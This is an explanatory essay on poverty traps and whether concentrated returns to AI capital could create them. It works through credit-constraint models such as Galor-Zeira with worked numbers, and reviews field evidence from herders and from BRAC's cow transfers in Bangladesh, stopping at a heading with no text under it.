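# Could concentrated returns to AI capital create lasting poverty traps?

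## What is a poverty trap, and how does it differ from inequality?

A poverty trap is a situation in which poverty itself keeps a person poor. Development economists have used the idea since the mid-twentieth century to explain why some households and countries stay poor while others that are no more able do not. The idea is now also relevant to AI, because if machines come to do much of the work, income will move from wages to the machines' owners, and people who own no machines may never catch up.

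Trammell and Patel present one of the strongest versions of that worry in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They expect that, without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything will end up belonging to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs. People in the AI industry discuss a looser version called the "permanent underclass". City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* describes the writer Jasmine Sun's account of this idea, in which people have a short time to build wealth before everyone's class position becomes fixed. Sun adds that most economists do not expect this.

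A society can be very unequal without having a poverty trap. It can also have a trap without inequality, as in a village where every family is stuck at the same low level of wealth.

*Poverty Traps*, a survey of the research by Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, reserves the term for cases with at least two steady states, the lower of which means absolute poverty. A steady state is a level of wealth to which a household returns after small shocks. Households below a threshold between the two slide towards the poor steady state, while those above it climb to the better one, so two people with the same skills can end up with different levels of wealth purely because one started with more.

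### The transition curve

Economists usually draw this as a transition curve, a graph of wealth tomorrow against wealth today. The table gives made-up numbers for three such curves.

| Wealth this year | Next year, with a trap | Next year, with a single low steady state | Next year, with slow escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 150 | 145 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 240 |
| 300 | 260 | 250 | 335 |
| 400 | 350 | 300 | 430 |
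| 500 | 500 | 350 | 525 |
| 600 | 660 | 400 | 620 |
| 800 | 880 | 500 | 810 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 1,200 | 1,100 | 700 | 1,190 |

In the trap column, a household with 400 has 350 a year later and keeps shrinking towards 200, while a household with 600 has 660 a year later and keeps growing towards 1,000. Wealth of exactly 500 stays constant, but this balance is unstable because losing even one unit starts a decline towards 200. Plotting next year's wealth against this year's gives an S-shaped curve that is shallow, then steep, then shallow again. The curve crosses the 45-degree line, where wealth is the same in both years, at 200, 500 and 1,000.

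According to Bandiera and colleagues, a smooth S-shaped curve is typical of health and nutrition, which improve gradually. An indivisible investment, such as a cow, instead produces a sudden jump at the threshold, because a household gets no milk until it can buy the whole animal. For a trap to form, the household must also be unable to borrow the money for the cow. The best-known model of such traps, by Galor and Zeira, starts from this borrowing constraint.

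### Three things that look like a trap

In the column with a single low steady state, everyone ends at 200. A household that starts with 1,000 has 600 the next year, then 400, and is soon as poor as its neighbors. Ghatak (2017), in *Persistence of Poverty and Anti-Poverty Policies*, writes the process as

k(next year) = s × A × f(k(this year)),

where k is wealth, s is the fraction of income that the household saves, f turns wealth into income, and A is productivity, which depends on institutions, roads and whatever else makes work pay. If each extra unit of wealth adds less income than the one before, the curve crosses the 45-degree line only once above zero, and a low A puts that crossing below the poverty line. Some authors call this a trap too. Kraay and McKenzie (2014), in *Do Poverty Traps Exist?*, do not, and neither do Bandiera and colleagues, because nobody in such a place would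 be better off in the long run for having started rich.

The last column shows a different case, slow escape, in which a household closes 5 percent of its remaining distance from 1,000 each year. A household that starts at 200 needs about forty years to reach 900, and a researcher with five years of data could easily mistake this for stagnation. Ghatak notes that low productivity and low saving, the usual causes of a low steady state, also tend to make convergence slow, so low steady states and slow convergence often occur together.

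A widening income gap can also be mistaken for a poverty trap when the poor gain too, as happened in the United States. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) shows that average inflation-adjusted income rose in every fifth of the population from 1979 to 2022. Before taxes and means-tested benefits, it more than doubled in the top fifth and rose much less elsewhere, while the top 1 percent's share of total income rose from 9 to 18 percent. After taxes and benefits, the Tax Foundation, a think tank, finds that average income doubled in the bottom fifth and grew by about 65 percent in the middle three fifths and 144 percent in the top fifth.

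The poorest group gained a great deal but still fell further behind the top. Much of its gain came from public spending. Medicaid and the related children's program, which pay for health care, grew from 9 to 48 percent of the bottom fifth's income before benefits. These figures cannot show whether a poverty trap exists, because a trap concerns what happens to particular households over time, and the bottom fifth of 2022 is not the same set of families as the bottom fifth of 1979.

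### What a single grant can do

Suppose a government makes a one-time grant of 350 to a household that has 200. If there is a poverty trap, the grant lifts the household to 550, above the threshold, and it then climbs to 1,000 without further help. If there is a single low steady state, half the grant is gone after a year and nearly all of it after five. If escape is possible but slow, the household was already heading for 1,000, and the grant gets it there about eleven years sooner.

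The size of the grant also matters. A grant of 250 would raise the household in the trap column to 450, just short of the threshold, and within ten years the household would be back near 200.

The definition matters because the right policy depends on why people are poor. Bandiera and colleagues argue that people in a trap need one concentrated transfer at the start, whereas people whose circumstances keep their earnings low need support for life. Kraay and McKenzie add that where there is only one steady state and it is low, a temporary push has no lasting effect unless it changes productivity itself. Ghatak argues that governments should identify the cause of poverty before choosing a policy. Loans may be cheaper than grants where people cannot borrow, but cash works better where they are too poor to save. If people lack a necessary skill or road, neither will do much until someone supplies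 it.

The same choice of remedy would arise with AI. If people stayed poor because their capital was below a threshold, a one-off grant of capital might be enough. If AI permanently lowered what people without capital could earn, they would need a continuing income.

### Why a vicious circle is not enough

Poor people save less, and saving less keeps them poor, but this cycle need not be a poverty trap. Kraay and McKenzie show this with two diagrams of a growing country.

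Output per person in the model is y = Ak^α, where k is capital per person and α is below one, so each added unit of capital raises output by less than the one before. The country saves a small fraction of its income until k reaches a level z, and a larger fraction after that. Capital per person grows whenever saving per person exceeds (n + δ)k, the amount needed to equip a growing population and replace worn-out machines.

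Suppose A is 1, α is one half, n + δ is 0.1, and the country saves 10 percent of its income when poor and 20 percent when richer. Capital settles at 1 at the low saving rate and at 4 at the high rate. If the threshold z is 2, a country that starts at 0.5 is trapped, because it stops growing at 1 and never reaches the level where its saving would rise. If z is 0.8, the same country passes the threshold on its way to 1, starts saving more, and grows to 4.

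Saving rises with income in both cases, so in both, poverty lowers saving and low saving in turn contributes to poverty. Only the position of z differs. A feedback loop is therefore necessary for a trap but not sufficient. Evidence that rich people get better AI tools, or earn more on their investments, and so become richer still, would show that such a loop exists, but not that anyone below a certain level of wealth is unable to rise.

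### Traits, shocks and traps

Bandiera and colleagues sort the causes of lasting poverty into traits, shocks and traps. A trait is a personal characteristic that keeps earnings low and that money does not change. A shock is bad luck, such as an illness or a failed harvest, and its effects fade with time if there is no threshold. Kraay and McKenzie divide the explanations slightly differently, listing traps, poor fundamentals, and the view that anyone can escape poverty through hard work and thrift, which implies that lasting poverty is a failure of effort.

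In practice the causes combine, and Bandiera and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for a single dominant one. For example, a shock matters far more when a threshold exists. In the trap column, a household at 1,000 will recover from losing 450 but not from losing 550.

Whether a threshold traps a household also depends on the household's traits. In the model that Bandiera and colleagues treat as standard, the most able households always find it worth saving up for the better occupation, however little they start with, and the least able never do. Starting wealth determines the outcome only for the households in between. So households below the threshold are not necessarily trapped by it, since some will save their way over it and others would fall back even if they started above it.

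### Poor by which standard?

The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) set the line for extreme poverty at $3.00 per person per day, in 2021 prices. This absolute line is based on what the poorest countries consider a basic minimum of food, clothing and shelter. About 838 million people lived below it in 2022. The bank also publishes a relative "societal" line, which changes with a country's income.

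AI could make a country rich enough that everyone has food, housing and medicine, while most people own nothing and have no prospect of owning anything. Under the definition that Bandiera and colleagues use, this would not be a poverty trap, because nobody would be absolutely poor. Trammell and Patel are mostly concerned with this sort of outcome. They warn that in an automated world a family that spends its fortune could hardly ever recover it, and they describe that family's fate as "at least relative" poverty.

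### Capital and labor

Capital means everything productive besides people's work, from a barber's chair to a factory. AI capital is the part that earns income from AI: chips, data centers, robots, and shares in the firms that own models and hardware. National income is divided into the labor share, which goes to workers, and the capital share, which goes to owners of capital. Trammell and Patel say the capital share in developed countries has historically been between 20 and 40 percent.

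How that share changes as capital accumulates depends on whether capital and labor are gross complements or gross substitutes. Trammell and Patel use hammers to illustrate gross complements. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers multiply, each hammer earns less and the workers who use them earn more.

Suppose an economy has capital worth 300 that earns 10 percent, or 30, and pays 70 in wages. The capital stock then doubles to 600. If the return drops to 4 percent and wages rise to 91, owners get 24 and the capital share falls from 30 to 21 percent, which means capital and labor are gross complements. If the return drops only to 9 percent and wages rise to 74, owners get 54 and the capital share rises to 42 percent, which means they are gross substitutes. Wages rise in both cases, even though labor's share falls in the second.

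### What would have to be true

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) complained of losing track of the parts of Trammell and Patel's argument. AI can create a lasting trap only if four separate claims are all true.

For concentrated returns to AI capital to create a poverty trap, income has to shift to capital, which may not happen. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), human work stays scarce and labor keeps a stable share of income in the long run if AI remains a tool or takes over only some essential tasks. The capital share heads towards 100 percent only when AI can do every essential task. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers scenarios ranging from one in which all incomes rise by the same proportion to one in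 which all the gains go to capital owners in the top fifth, but assigns them no probabilities. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), a speech Barr gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, describes a possible future in which AI reduces inequality by helping the least skilled workers most.

Ownership has to stay concentrated. It already starts that way in the US, where, according to Barr, the bottom half of households hold less than 3 percent of wealth and the top tenth hold 59 percent. Growiec and colleagues assume that inequality in capital ownership stays constant unless policy changes it, and they do not try to explain where it comes from.

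For a poverty trap to exist, people without capital must be unable to acquire it. This claim separates a trap from ordinary inequality, and it is the least obvious of the four. Nobody can buy a small fraction of a living cow, but anyone with a wage can buy a few dollars' worth of an index fund, so a threshold would have to come from something other than indivisibility. People might have nothing left to save after paying for food and rent, or the investments that pay best might be closed to small savers. Trammell and Patel say the latter is already true of many AI companies, whose shares trade only in private markets.

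Governments would also have to let this happen. Growiec and colleagues predict that a narrow group will capture most of the gains only "absent any redistributive policy". Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier in one respect, since a society that no longer depends on human effort has less need to reward it. But they also expect redistribution to become harder in another respect, because factories that need no workers can move to whichever country taxes them least.

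## How can lack of credit keep a family poor for generations?

A family just below a threshold could escape if someone lent it the difference, so a theory of poverty traps has to explain why nobody does. The best-known explanation, in Galor and Zeira's *Income distribution and macroeconomics* (1993), concerns schooling and starts from two facts. A degree is worth little until the student has paid for all of it, and a poor student who borrows pays more interest than a rich student earns on savings. Under certain conditions, these facts are enough to keep some families poorer than others forever, even if all are equally able.

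In the model, each person lives for two periods and has one parent and one child. People have the same ability and differ only in their inheritance, x. A young person either works for the unskilled wage, v, or goes to school, which costs h. In the second period, those who skipped school earn v again and those who studied earn the skilled wage, w. Savings earn interest at rate r, but students borrow at a higher rate, i. Everyone leaves a fixed share, s, of lifetime wealth to their child and consumes the rest. The country is small and open to world finance, so its families' choices do not affect r or w. In the basic version, v is constant too.

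### Why borrowing costs more

Galor and Zeira (1988), in *Income Distribution and Macroeconomics*, the working-paper version of the article, trace the gap between i and r to the cost of making people repay. A borrower can move away and default, so the lender spends money keeping track of her. Evading a lender who spends z costs the borrower βz, where β is greater than one. The lender spends just enough to make running away as expensive as repaying, and competition among lenders holds the interest rate down to what covers their costs. The result is

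i = (1 + βr) / (β − 1),

which is always above r and does not depend on the size of the loan. If r is 0.5 per generation and β is 2, then i is 2. A student who borrows 5 repays 15, of which 7.5 covers the lender's money and interest and the other 7.5 goes on tracking her. These rates sound extreme, but over a thirty-year generation they come to about 1.4 and 3.7 percent a year.

Firms borrow at r in this model because they cannot easily disappear to avoid repaying. Galor (2011) adds in *Inequality, Human Capital Formation and the Process of Development* that education is poor collateral because a lender cannot repossess it as it could a house.

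### The three bequest equations

A child's inheritance depends on what the parent inherited and whether the parent studied:

- Unskilled parent: s[(x + v)(1 + r) + v]
- Skilled parent who borrowed, with x below h: s[w − (h − x)(1 + i)]
- Skilled parent who did not need to borrow, with x at or above h: s[w + (x − h)(1 + r)]

For example, if s = 0.5, r = 0.5, i = 2, h = 10, w = 24 and v = 0.8, the equations become 0.75x + 1, 1.5x − 3 and 0.75x + 4.5. Together they form an S-shaped transition curve.

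School is worth borrowing for only above a cutoff,

f = [v(2 + r) + h(1 + i) − w] / (i − r),

which is 5.33 here. The threshold that decides a family's long-run fate is slightly higher:

g = s[h(1 + i) − w] / [s(1 + i) − 1] = 6.

Families below the threshold end up at the poor steady state, sv(2 + r) / [1 − s(1 + r)] = 4, and those above it end up at the rich one, s[w − h(1 + r)] / [1 − s(1 + r)] = 18.

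A young person who inherits 5 has to borrow another 5 to go to school. She would then repay 15 out of her wage of 24 and have 9 left. If she works instead, she ends up with 9.5, so she skips school and leaves her child 4.75. If she could borrow at the savers' rate, she would go to school, repay only 7.5 and keep 16.5.

Someone who inherits 7 borrows only 3 and keeps 15 after repaying 9, compared with 12.5 from unskilled work. Her child inherits 7.5 and so needs a smaller loan than she did.

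| Generation | Inheritance, first family | Inheritance, second family | Inheritance, third family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.75 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 4.75 | 5.63 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 4.56 | 5.44 | 8.25 |
| 4 | 4.42 | 5.16 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 4.32 | 4.87 | 11.06 |
| 6 | 4.24 | 4.65 | 12.80 |
| 7 | 4.18 | 4.49 | 14.10 |
| 8 | 4.13 | 4.37 | 15.07 |

The family that starts at 5.75 sends three generations to school. Schooling leaves each of them better off, but repaying the debt takes so much of the gain that each child inherits less than the parent did. The fourth generation inherits less than 5.33 and doesn't go to school. A researcher who looked only at the first generation would count this family as having escaped the poverty trap.

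### How special are the conditions?

Two stable steady states exist only if four conditions hold. First, s(1 + r) must be below 1, or fortunes would grow without limit. Second, s(1 + i) must be above 1, so that each extra unit a borrowing family inherits adds more than one unit to the next bequest. Third, a skilled parent who inherited exactly h must leave more than h. Fourth, the poor steady state must lie below the cutoff f. The values in the illustration meet all four conditions.

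Galor and Zeira assume the second condition because otherwise everyone ends up in the same occupation, which they consider unrealistic and not very interesting. The condition is harder to meet when parents leave a smaller share of their lifetime wealth, and half is a large share. If they left a tenth, i would have to exceed 900 percent per generation, or about 8 percent a year, which is still not unusual for a loan without collateral.

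The threshold falls if schooling gets cheaper, skilled work pays better, borrowing costs less or parents leave more, and AI could change several of these at once. Even a small change can eliminate the trap. If schooling cost 9 instead of 10, the cutoff f would fall to 3.33, and families at the poor steady state of 4 could then profitably go to school.

A new technology that raises the skilled wage can either widen the gap between rich and poor or close it. In the illustration, raising the wage from 24 to 25 lifts the rich steady state to 20 but leaves the poor at 4, because the threshold falls only to 5, still above 4. Raising the wage to 27 removes the trap, and everyone eventually reaches a steady state of 24. Galor and Zeira find both outcomes in a version of the model with variable wages. In that version, an innovation brings a moderately poor country to equality, but in a very poor country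 it benefits only workers who are already skilled.

Galor accepts that free public schools reduce the effect of inequality but argues that some of it remains, even if they make h zero. Students still give up wages while they study, and richer parents can give more help at home and choose better schools.

A government could also pay for schooling and recover the money by taxing skilled workers later. Galor and Zeira point out that this avoids the cost of tracking individual borrowers. In the illustration, a tax of 15 per skilled worker would repay the 10 with interest. A student who inherited 5 would end up with 16.5, the same as if she had borrowed at the savers' rate. The scheme works only if taxes are harder to evade than private debts.

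### From one family to a country

Because prices are constant in the basic model, the families that stay poor are those that started below 6. If a hundred families share 700 equally, each starts with 7 and they all reach 18. If ten families instead start with 34 each and ninety with 4 each, the total is still 700, but average wealth falls from 7 to 5.4 in the long run.

In a poorer country, inequality can raise average income. If a hundred families have 5 each, they all sink to 4. If half have 3 and half have 7, the poorer half end up at 4 and the richer half reach 18, so the average rises to 11. Galor concludes that inequality reduces long-run income in countries rich enough for the average family to clear the threshold, and can raise it in poorer ones.

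### Workers, the self-employed and employers

In the Galor-Zeira model, anyone can borrow if they pay enough interest. Real lenders often refuse to lend even at a high interest rate, because a higher rate increases the debt and gives the borrower more reason to default.

Suppose a borrower who runs off without repaying loses the land she pledged and also risks punishment, a risk she would pay 5 to avoid. Leaving interest aside, she will repay any debt up to the value of the land plus 5, so a careful lender will lend no more than that. A workshop costs 8 and a factory costs 30. A household with land worth 2 can borrow 7, which is too little for either. A household with land worth 10 can borrow 15 and open the workshop, and one with land worth 25 can borrow 30 and open the factory. Offering to pay more interest would not help the poorest household, because it has too little to lose. Better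 courts would help by making punishment more likely.

In *Occupational Choice and the Process of Development*, Banerjee and Newman (1993) explain how wealth determines people's class. The poor work for wages, people in the middle work for themselves, and the wealthy become employers who supervise others. Employment appears only if wealth is unequal enough; otherwise, people are either self-employed or live at subsistence level. If everyone could open a workshop, few would want to work for someone else, and if nobody could afford a factory, there would be no one to hire workers.

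The starting distribution of wealth can therefore determine what kind of economy a country ends up with. In one of Banerjee and Newman's examples, it determines whether the economy prospers or stagnates, and in another, whether it develops widespread cottage industry or factories with hired workers.

Luck poses a problem for the basic Galor-Zeira model. A large enough windfall would take a family over the threshold, and a large enough loss would bring it back, so over many generations chance should move families between rich and poor. Galor cites Banerjee and Newman as showing that the starting distribution of wealth matters despite such shocks, as long as wages respond to it. The balance between job seekers and employers, and with it the wage, may then stay the same while individual families rise and fall. In that case the economy is trapped even though no family is stuck in poverty for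 good.

### What happens when wages and interest rates adjust?

The combined choices of many families change the wage and the interest rate, even though one family's choices do not. A threshold that one family faces at today's prices might therefore disappear as the economy develops.

Matsuyama (2000), in *Endogenous Inequality*, models a credit market in which the interest rate and the distribution of wealth evolve together. Depending on the model's parameter values, the rich may stay rich at the expense of the poor, or their wealth may eventually trickle down and pull the poor out of poverty. So showing that one household cannot escape poverty does not show that a society will stay divided.

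Rising wages can also end a trap. In the second version of Galor and Zeira's model, the unskilled wage rises as fewer people do unskilled work. If few enough families start below the threshold, the wage is high enough for them to save and study. That makes unskilled workers scarcer, and the wage keeps rising until skilled and unskilled workers have the same net lifetime income. If too many families start below the threshold, the wage stays low and the division lasts.

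In the basic illustration, the poor steady state is five times the unskilled wage, so any wage above 1.2 would raise it past the threshold of 6.

Grants to enough families would therefore raise wages even for people who received nothing, whereas a grant to one family helps only that family. The same mechanism makes an unequal country more vulnerable to a fall in demand for unskilled work. Galor and Zeira find that workers in an equal country can afford to retrain and suffer no lasting loss, while in an unequal one the number of skilled workers does not change in the long run and unskilled wages stay lower.

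Interest rates are central to the best-known account of trickle-down, a 1997 model by Aghion and Bolton. As Nakajima and Nakamura (2009) summarize it in *The Credit Market, the Rich, and the Poor*, more money becomes available for the poor to borrow and invest as the rich accumulate capital. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in the illustration while wages and β stay the same, the borrowing rate falls from 2 to 1.6 and the threshold from 6 to 3.33. Families that had settled at 4 can then go to school and grow richer, but only because r has fallen far enough. According to Galor, Aghion and Bolton also found that redistribution makes the economy more efficient and speeds up the trickle-down.

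In Nakajima and Nakamura's model, better credit doesn't help everyone equally. Even the rich start in a poverty trap, and the first improvements in lending free only them. The poor can borrow a little at high rates, which raises their incomes, but after repaying they have nothing to leave their children. The interest they pay makes the rich wealthier. The poor begin to accumulate wealth only once credit improves beyond a certain point, and until then the wealth gap grows even though poverty becomes less severe.

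### Traps without an indivisible investment

Galor and Zeira's trap needs an indivisible investment, but two later models do without one. Nakajima and Nakamura credit Piketty's 1997 model with showing that imperfect credit alone can produce several steady states. High interest rates limit how much people with little wealth can borrow and invest, so they build up capital more slowly, and the shortage of capital keeps rates high. The same economy could also settle at a lower rate with more capital. As in Banerjee and Newman's model, individual families can move up and down while the economy as a whole is stuck.

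In Moav's 2002 model, poor families stay poor and rich families stay rich, even though people can buy any amount of education, with diminishing returns. The model assumes that the rich pass on a larger share of their income than the poor. Nakajima and Nakamura use a bequest rule with this property. With one choice of numbers, a parent leaves 2 less than half their income, or nothing if that is negative. A parent with an income of 4 leaves nothing, one with 8 leaves a quarter of it, and one with 40 leaves 45 percent. A poor child then gets little education because there is no money for it, although even a small amount would pay well.

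This assumption has some support. In *From Physical to Human Capital Accumulation*, Galor and Moav (2004) cite research by Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, who found that US saving rates rise from 3 percent in the lowest fifth of incomes to 25 percent in the highest. Moav's version is probably more relevant to AI capital, which people can buy in small amounts.

However, imperfect credit does not always produce lasting inequality. Galor notes that inequality between families does not persist in Loury's 1981 model, even though the model includes credit constraints. Ability in that model varies at random from one generation to the next, so rich families sometimes have less able children and poor families more able ones. Traps arise most easily in models where everyone has the same ability, as Galor and Zeira assume.

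### Could parents save their way across?

In the basic model, parents leave the same share of their wealth regardless of how it would affect their descendants. A parent who planned further ahead might live on less so that a grandchild could go to school.

In an appendix, Galor and Zeira drop the fixed share and instead assume that parents care about their children's well-being, and so indirectly about all later generations. They show that families with almost nothing may still stay unskilled forever if schooling and borrowing are expensive enough and the unskilled wage is high enough to make remaining unskilled tolerable. This result is weaker than the main model's because it shows only that a trap is possible.

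In the illustration, such parents would escape the poor steady state. A family that stays at 4 consumes 4 in every generation. Instead, the first generation could consume 2.5 and leave 5.5, the second could consume 3.5 and leave 7, and the third could consume 5 and leave 10. Every later generation could consume 14. The family prefers this second path if it has the logarithmic utility that Galor and Zeira use and each generation values the next one's well-being at two thirds of its own. It would stay poor only if 2.5 were too little to live on, or if parents did not look that far ahead.

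How many real families could save enough to escape the poverty trap depends on how close to subsistence they live, so fieldwork is needed to estimate it.

### When equality became useful for growth

Economists once thought inequality helped countries grow, because the rich save more and their savings pay for factories. Galor and Moav argue that this was true only early in the Industrial Revolution, because the main source of growth later changed from physical capital to human capital, meaning people's skills and education.

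A factory produces about as much with one owner as with a hundred, but spending on education produces more skill when it is spread across many people, because each person can absorb only so much. Suppose a person's skill equals the square root of the amount spent on their schooling. Spending 100 on one person produces 10 units of skill, while spending 1 on each of a hundred people produces 100. A country that depends on skills therefore loses output when poor people cannot borrow to study.

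In Galor and Moav's account, inequality helped bring about this change. The rich accumulated machines, which raised the demand for skilled workers, and education began to pay better. A more equal distribution of income then helped growth because more families could afford to educate their children. As wages rose further, fewer families needed to borrow, and the distribution of income mattered less for growth.

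Their historical figures fit this sequence. Physical capital accounted for an average of 56 percent of growth in US output per person between 1800 and 1890, but only 21 percent between 1929 and 1966. Education's contribution rose from about 11 percent in 1890–1915 to about 20 percent in 1915–1999. In England, male literacy stayed at around 65 percent in the first phase of the Industrial Revolution and approached 100 percent by the end of the nineteenth century. School enrollment among ten-year-olds rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900.

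These numbers show that skills became more important, but not that equality made countries grow faster. Galor and Moav call the research on that question inconclusive.

Galor argues that the change also gave factory owners a reason to support public schools, because they profited from an educated workforce, whereas large landowners resisted because they wanted to keep workers on the land. In this account, the owners of capital helped pay for schooling that offered workers a way out of poverty because they needed skilled people to run their machines. They would have less reason to do so if machines could do the skilled work.

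## Have researchers found such traps among poor households?

Researchers have found signs of poverty traps among some very poor rural households, mostly in places where keeping animals is the only good way to earn a living. Economists disagree about how strong the best-known evidence is, and a new team's reanalysis in 2026 reopened the debate.

### Why traps are hard to detect

If a trap exists, few households will be near its threshold, because they move away from it in both directions. A survey mostly finds households close to one steady state or the other, so it provides little evidence about what would happen to a household in between. Researchers therefore need shocks that push households into that range. Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, point out that such shocks must be big enough to bring households near the threshold but small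 enough not to obscure the relationship between current and future wealth.

Richer households also differ from poorer ones in skill, health and location, and these differences alone can produce a curve that looks like a trap. Suppose no household faces a threshold. Some are heading for a wealth of 200 and others for 1,000, and each closes half the remaining distance every year. Nine in ten households that now have 400 are heading for 200, and nine in ten that now have 800 are heading for 1,000. On average, the households at 400 will have 340 next year and those at 800 will have 860. A researcher would infer a threshold somewhere between 400 and 800, but a grant would have no lasting effect on any of these households.

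Averaging can also hide a real trap. If only some households face a threshold, Bandiera and colleagues note, the average curve may look smooth.

### The skeptical case

Kraay and McKenzie concluded in 2014 that traps of this kind were unlikely except in very remote places or where poverty severely distorts people's decisions. Part of their evidence was that the poorest fifth of countries grew by an average of 2.2 percent a year from 1960 to 2010, a rate that almost triples output in fifty years. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that poor countries in general are stuck. But some of those countries may not have grown, and families can be stuck even in a growing country, so household data are more informative here.

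Arunachalam and Shenoy (2017) devised a test that does not require drawing the whole curve. Without a trap, a household that looks unusually rich has probably had a lucky year, so the richer it looks, the more likely it is to become poorer afterwards. If there is a trap, that likelihood drops suddenly at the threshold. With a threshold of 500, for example, a household at 450 tends to become poorer, while one at 550 tends to become richer.

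Researchers applied the test to 7,500 rural Indian households, surveyed three times over about thirty years. Bandiera and colleagues report that the researchers found no trap, either in the stagnant 1970s or in the growth years from 1982 to 1999. Instead, households converged to wealth levels that differed by caste, and the upper castes settled at three times the wealth of disadvantaged ones. Many families were poor for life, but a one-off grant would not have changed that, because caste, not starting wealth, determined where they ended up.

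Researchers used to consider hunger a leading candidate for a poverty trap, since people who cannot afford to eat well cannot work hard and so earn less. This loop can trap people only if two effects multiply to more than one: the percentage rise in food consumption when income rises by 1 percent, and the percentage rise in income when nutrition improves by 1 percent. Recent cash-transfer experiments put the first effect between 0.03 and 0.78. Even at the top of that range, 1 percent better nutrition would have to raise income by about 1.3 percent, which Bandiera and colleagues think is unlikely for adults. They leave open the possibility of a trap between generations, because nutrition in early childhood affects what a person can earn later. They also find that poverty has a modest and mostly temporary effect on adults' thinking through constant worry about money.

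### Herders in Ethiopia and Kenya

The clearest evidence for traps comes from cattle herders. Lybbert and colleagues followed 55 herding households in southern Ethiopia over 17 years and found that herds below a threshold of 15 to 20 cattle tended to shrink, while larger herds tended to grow. A family needs roughly that many cattle to migrate to better pasture each season. Other researchers later found similar patterns in northern Kenya.

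Fifty-five households is a small sample, but herders' behavior in crises supports the idea of a threshold. In Kenya, Janzen and Carter used randomly distributed discounts on livestock insurance to study how families cope with bad years. Families with more than about 10 to 15 animals, counting other livestock as fractions or multiples of a cow, mostly sold some to keep eating normally, while those with fewer ate less and kept their animals. In Burkina Faso, poorer households replaced only 2 to 4 percent of lost income by selling livestock, compared with 53 to 94 percent for richer ones. Eating less to keep a cow makes sense if a family that loses it would never recover. In Zimbabwe, households that protected their animals during a drought had young children whose growth was permanently stunted.

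Even among the Ethiopian herders, the trap did not apply to everyone. Santos and Barrett used the same data to estimate how productive each household was, and found that only households of above-average ability faced a threshold. The others ended up with small herds whatever they started with.

### Cows in Bangladesh

In *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (2022), Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues looked for a trap in a larger and slightly more varied economy. They worked with BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organization that gives very poor women training, temporary income support and an asset worth about 9,045 taka, or $490 at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices. This combination is known as a graduation program. Of the eligible women, 91 percent chose a cow.

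The researchers followed about 6,000 extremely poor households from 2007 to 2018. They randomly chose 20 of BRAC's 40 local areas to start the program in 2007, and the rest waited until after the 2011 survey.

Most poor women in these villages worked as farm laborers or maids, while richer women raised livestock. Households clustered around two levels of productive assets, about 280 taka and about 650,000 taka, with very few in between. The transfer moved more than 3,000 households into that gap, where a threshold would be if one existed.

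Balboni and colleagues drew the transition curve by comparing each household's wealth in 2007, plus the local price of a cow, with its wealth in 2011. They counted animals, tools, vehicles and land as wealth. They converted the amounts to logarithms, so that equal distances on the graph represent equal percentage changes. At each level of starting wealth, they averaged the 2011 wealth of households that had started near that level, giving the closest ones the most weight.

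The result was an S-shaped curve that crossed the 45-degree line from below at 9,309 taka ($504). Over four years, households that started below this level lost an average of 14 percent of their assets, while those that started above it gained an average of 16 percent.

A typical cow cost 9,000 taka, so a woman who owned nothing else was about 300 taka below the threshold, roughly the cost of a cart or a cattle shed. Balboni and colleagues think these extra assets explain why some women escaped poverty and others did not, because a woman with a cart could sell milk at better prices in distant markets, and nobody would rent her one for a day a week. They acknowledge that other mechanisms may have contributed.

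The gap between households above and below the threshold kept widening. Two years after the transfer, those above it spent less than the others, apparently because they were investing more. By the eleventh year, their annual consumption had increased by about 3,500 taka relative to the others', and their lead in productive assets had grown by about 10,700 taka, much of it in land.

#### Were 97 percent in the wrong job?

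Balboni and colleagues also estimated how many women would have done different work if they had owned more capital. They inferred each woman's skill with livestock, and how much she disliked each kind of work, from the hours she worked before the program and two years into it. They then calculated what work she would do if she had as much capital as her middle- and upper-class neighbors.

At the start, 98 percent of the women who worked did only wage labor. The model implied that with more capital, 90 percent would do best working only with livestock, 8 percent combining livestock with wage labor, and 2 percent doing only wage labor. The share in the wrong occupation is given as 97 percent in the article's introduction and 96 percent in its detailed results. The researchers could make these estimates for only 65 percent of the poor women. For that group, they valued the gains from better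 work at $16 million in each period, compared with a one-time cost of $1 million to bring everyone up to the threshold.

The comparison is less favorable than it looks, because the model gives each woman 43,701 taka of capital, nearly five times the value of the transfer. The comparison shows that poor women could make good use of much more wealth, but not that a cow and a cart would be enough for them to reach it. McKenzie argues in the World Bank's *The dangers of taking theory too literally* that a bigger reason for their poverty is that they have almost no schooling and live in the wrong place. The upper steady state on the original curve, he notes, is also only about $800, compared with $410 for the lower one, so even the households that escaped were still poor.

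### Were the better-off recipients different to begin with?

BRAC gave out cows in randomly chosen areas, but cart ownership was not randomly assigned. Households that already owned a cart might also have been more skilled or better connected, and might have done better for that reason. Balboni and colleagues gave three replies to this objection.

The researchers first looked at the control villages, where nobody had yet received a cow. Poor households there that owned slightly more than others tended to fall back towards a single low level of assets, so they were not already on the way up. The researchers accept that the control group cannot show how these households would have responded to a cow.

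The researchers also adjusted for age, schooling, literacy, health and anxiety, and the S-shape remained. These adjustments account for differences the survey measured, but not for a talent for raising animals that shows only once someone has an animal.

Their last check compared households that started with the same assets but faced different thresholds. A woman who saves more, or lives where cows earn more, should need less wealth to escape poverty. Households above their own estimated threshold gained 14 to 18 percent, and those below lost 10 to 18 percent. But the women with low thresholds also had better prospects, so they might have done better even without a threshold. Balboni and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that passing the low threshold made no difference to women who should have faced the high one.

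### What happened when others reanalyzed the data

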